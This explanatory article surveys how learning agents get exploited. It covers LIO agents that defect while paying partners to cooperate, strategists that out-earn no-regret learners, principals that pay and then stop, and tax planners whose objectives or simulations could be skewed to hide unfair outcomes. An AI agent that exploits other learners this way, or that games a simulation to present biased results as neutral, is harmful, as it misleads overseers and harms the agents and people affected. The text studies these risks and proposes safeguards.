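In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that use Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO) pay each other to cooperate. Yang and colleagues also paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, which can receive payments but can't make them. The LIO agent learned to defect while paying its partner to cooperate. Their joint reward was close to −3, the total when the LIO agent gets 0 and its partner gets −3 before payments. The total would have been −2 if both had cooperated and −4 if both had defected.

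Who gains depends on how large the payment is and who bears its cost. The payment has to exceed 1, as it does with two LIO agents.

| Outcome | LIO agent | Ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | −2 | −2 |
| Both cooperate, no payments | −1 | −1 |
| LIO agent defects and pays 1.1 from its own reward | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| LIO agent defects and pays 1.1 at no cost to itself | 0 | −1.9 |
| LIO agent defects and pays 3 at no cost to itself | 0 | 0 |

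If the LIO agent funds a payment of 1.1 itself, the pair gains 1 compared with mutual defection, and the LIO agent keeps 0.9 of it. The partner is slightly better off than without payments, but much worse off than under mutual cooperation. The LIO agent has no reason to cooperate in return, since that would lower its reward by 1 without reducing the payment its partner needs.

In this experiment, however, Yang and colleagues set the penalty for giving rewards to zero and capped payments at 3. Nothing discouraged payments up to that cap, so the outcome may have been closer to the last row, where both agents do equally well. The experiment therefore shows that a LIO agent will defect against a partner that can't pay it, but it doesn't show how much the partner loses.

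A two-player version of Escape Room with fixed roles gives clearer evidence of harm. Only agent A can leave by the door, which earns it 10, and only agent B can pull the lever, which gives it a reward of −1. A is a LIO agent and B is an ordinary learner. Their total reward came close to the maximum of 9, but B averaged between −1 and 0, less than the 0 it could have had by never moving. Yang and colleagues explain that B learned to pull the lever early in training and, as it explored less, could keep pulling even when A's incentives no longer made up for the penalty.

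The lever agent from the meta-gradient example shows how long such a habit can last. The size of its updates is proportional to p(1 − p), which is only about 0.01 when it pulls the lever 99% of the time. If payments stop then, it needs about 110 updates to fall back to 50%. With one round per update, it pulls the lever roughly 100 times without being paid.

Yang and colleagues warn that preventing an agent from misusing its incentive function to exploit others remains an open problem. They suggest drawing on research into reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its own reward. A LIO agent is designed to change other agents' rewards, so the tampering here would be part of its normal operation.

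### Earning more from a learner than from a rational opponent

The Stackelberg value is the most a leader can earn in a Stackelberg game against a rational follower. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that under mild conditions a strategic player can average almost this much against any no-regret learner, and that it can earn more against some of them.

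The vulnerable learners are mean-based: they rarely choose an action whose total past reward is clearly below that of the best action. Several standard algorithms, including multiplicative weights and EXP3, are mean-based. After a long history, these totals take many rounds to reflect a change in the other player's behavior.

Deng and colleagues give an example similar to the following game. The first number in each cell is the strategic player's reward, and the second is the learner's.

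| Strategic player's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategic player wants the combination of Bottom and Right. But a rational opponent that expects Bottom more than half the time will play Middle, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose the strategic player instead plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. In the first half, the learner learns to prefer Left, whose total rises to 5. Five rounds of Bottom erase that lead. Middle is now the best response to Bottom, but its total is about −500 and doesn't reach Right's total of 0 until the final round. The learner therefore plays Right for most of the second half, and the strategic player averages nearly 1 per round over the whole game.

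The learner ends with a total payoff of about 0. No fixed action would have earned it more, so by the usual definition it has no regret. The strategic player also needs much less information than a LIO agent. It must know the payoffs and the length of the game, but not the learner's parameters or exact update rule.

An owner can also exploit other learners by misinforming its own agent, as in the earlier example of two competing firms. Kolumbus and Nisan give another example in which one player has an action that is best whatever the other does. That player's owner exaggerates the payoff of a different action to its agent, which changes what the other agent learns and raises the owner's true payoff from 2 to nearly 3.5.

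### Paying and then stopping

*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal that pays an agent for successful work. In the main example, a success is worth 1 to the principal, and the agent can choose among three levels of effort.

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

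The principal has to pay a rational agent 2/3 per success to get high effort, because the agent would prefer medium effort at any lower rate. This leaves the principal 1/3 per round. Paying 1/3 per success gets medium effort and also leaves the principal 1/3 per round on average, and no other fixed payment does better.

Now suppose the agent is a mean-based learner and the work lasts 1,200 rounds. The principal pays slightly more than 2/3 per success for the first 600 rounds and nothing after that. Ignoring the small extra payment and the time the agent takes to learn, the expected results are:

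| Rounds | Payment per success | Effort | Principal earns | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 600 | 2/3 | High | 200 | 100 |
| 601 to 1,200 | 0 | Medium | 300 | −100 |
| Whole period | | | 500 | 0 |
| Fixed payment of 2/3 throughout | 2/3 | High | 400 | 200 |

A rational agent would stop working in round 601. But the learner acts on its totals, which stand at 100 for both medium and high effort and 0 for no effort. Each unpaid round lowers the high-effort total by 1/2 and the medium-effort total by 1/6, so the learner switches to medium effort and continues until that total reaches 0 in round 1,200.

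With a fixed payment, the principal has to leave the agent a surplus of 1/6 per round above the cost of high effort, or the agent would choose medium effort instead. The principal's additional profit comes from stopping payment and recovering this surplus as unpaid work.

Deng and colleagues prove that a no-regret learner with only two actions can't be exploited in this way. If an agent only chooses whether to pull a lever, and loses 1 unit of reward by pulling it, a fixed incentive just above 1 is enough to make it pull and leaves almost no surplus to recover. Agent B in Escape Room also chose between two positions and still ended up worse off, but it was not a no-regret learner in that experiment, since it would have earned more by staying put.

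Guruganesh and colleagues prove that paying and then stopping is the best plan against mean-based agents when the work can only succeed or fail. But the plan requires the principal to know when the work will end. If the work in the example continued without pay until round 1,800, the agent would stop making an effort after round 1,200, and the principal would average 0.28 per round. The advantage the principal can guarantee over a fixed payment shrinks as the range of possible end dates widens.

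The agent doesn't always lose from such a plan. In some settings, the best fixed payment produces little effort, and both sides do better if the planner pays generously at first and then stops paying. In those settings, an agent that resists manipulation would earn less than one that doesn't.

### Learning rules that resist

Swap regret is stricter than ordinary regret. For each action the learner chose, it measures how much better another action would have done in the same rounds. In the 1,200-round example, the agent made medium effort only in the unpaid half. Making no effort in those rounds would have saved it 100, so it has substantial swap regret despite having no ordinary regret.

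Deng and colleagues prove that a strategic player can't average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner whose average swap regret goes to zero. The principal in the contract example would do no better against such a learner than with a fixed payment.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that this protection can take effect very slowly and requires stronger conditions in games with private information or several moves. An episode of Gather-Trade-Build has 1,000 steps, so a guarantee for single-move games doesn't carry over to it.

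Protecting each learner separately may not protect a population. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) proves that a strategic player can manipulate two learners even when each has no swap regret. In its example, each learner tries to match the strategic player's move, and that player earns a reward only when the two learners choose differently. If the player always made the same move, both learners would soon match it and the player would earn nothing. By alternating between two moves, the player keeps both learners close to even odds, so they disagree about half the time.

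Computing the best manipulation can be very hard. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) cites a proof that finding even a nearly optimal strategy against multiplicative weights is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies the same difficulty for mean-based learners. But an exploiter doesn't need the best strategy; the plan in the contract example is just one payment and a date to stop.

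### A planner with a bad objective or a distorted simulation

A tax planner has more power than a principal because agents usually can't leave the tax system. Zheng and colleagues list the freedom to choose any objective as an advantage of the AI Economist, but it also allows objectives that sound neutral and favor a few agents. Since total income in the AI Economist simulations was highest without taxes, a planner trained only to raise total income would probably learn to abolish redistribution. Even equality times productivity, which looks balanced, gives no weight to the richest agent's income.

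The earlier warning from Zheng and colleagues, that someone could increase inequality and hide behind the AI's results, applies to a future, larger version of their simulation. They consider the current version too limited for this kind of misuse.

Someone who wanted low taxes on high incomes could manipulate the result without changing the objective. The best tax rate falls as people respond more strongly to tax, so the manipulator could build a simulation in which high earners respond very strongly, then present the learned rates as a neutral finding.

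Leaving people out of the simulation can have a similar effect, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose four agents each earn more than 9 coins, a fifth earns nothing, and the planner considers a 10% tax on the first 9 coins of income. The four earners each pay 0.90, and the revenue is split equally, so each of the five agents receives 0.72. The fifth agent gains 0.72, and the others each lose 0.18. If the simulation leaves out the fifth agent, everyone pays 0.90 and gets 0.90 back, so the planner sees no benefit in the tax.

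Such distortions could be hard to spot in the learned tax schedule. Some of the AI Economist's schedules already look odd, so a strange rate wouldn't be a clear sign of manipulation.

### Safeguards for the agents

Yang and colleagues suggest that future LIO agents could accept or reject incentives based on how the giver behaves, but they don't test this. Christoffersen and colleagues did test a form of refusal, since their contracts take effect only if every agent accepts.

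The right to refuse protects an agent only from doing worse than it would without the deal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ordinary learner gets −1.9 if it accepts a payment of 1.1 and −2 if it refuses, so it should accept. The right to refuse also doesn't help much against a principal that stops paying, because the agent could already stop working but its learning rule keeps it from doing so. A contract that binds the principal for the whole game would help more.

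Experiments with LIO already cap payments at 2 or 3, depending on the game, but Yang and colleagues chose these caps to make cooperation worthwhile and didn't test whether they prevent exploitation. A cap low enough to prevent exploitation may also prevent cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, payments must exceed 1 both for two LIO agents to cooperate and for one LIO agent to exploit an ordinary learner.

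In the contract example, a cap of 1/2 per success would remove the principal's gain from stopping payment, but it would also rule out high effort. A minimum payment of 1/3 per success would work better, because the principal could still offer 2/3 but couldn't average more than 1/3 per round by cutting the payment later. This follows from the example's numbers, and an experiment would have to show whether it works with other learners.

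Some simulations, including the AI Economist, already show agents the current rules to help them adapt. But knowing the current rule doesn't protect a mean-based learner from exploitation, because the result of Guruganesh and colleagues holds even when the agent can see what every action would earn. The agent would need to know in advance that payments will stop and have a learning rule that takes this into account. Published rules can also help agents mislead the planner.

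Outsiders may benefit more from publication. Zheng and colleagues call for inspectable code, full transparency and model cards, which are short documents that describe a model and its risks. With the code, a critic could change the elasticity or add a missing group and see how the tax rates change. Zheng and colleagues committed to releasing their simulation and sample training code, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prevent misuse.

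Reporting each agent's welfare would expose some of the problems that totals hide. In the Escape Room experiment with fixed roles, a total close to 9 looks like a complete success, but the separate rewards show that B would have done better by staying put. Yang and colleagues report both rewards, and Zheng and colleagues report each agent's income and transfers. These figures still need a suitable comparison, because a reward of −1.9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma is slightly better than mutual defection but much worse than mutual cooperation.

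Reporting also doesn't change what a planner optimizes. Gallego tested a stronger measure by making the worst-off agent's return the objective, which led agents to take turns cleaning.

Having an independent body choose the objective is still mostly a proposal. In the closest experiments, Koster and colleagues let participants vote on mechanisms, and Karten and colleagues let simulated workers vote on planners. LIO has no common objective for such a body to choose, because each owner decides what its own agent maximizes.

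An independent body could set a tax planner's welfare formula before training. It would also need to check the simulation's assumptions, because whoever builds the simulation could influence the tax rates through them. Zheng and colleagues asked two outside experts, a law school dean and an AI project lead at the World Economic Forum, to review the paper and its ethical risks. Both agreed that it was safe to publish, but neither chose the planner's objective.
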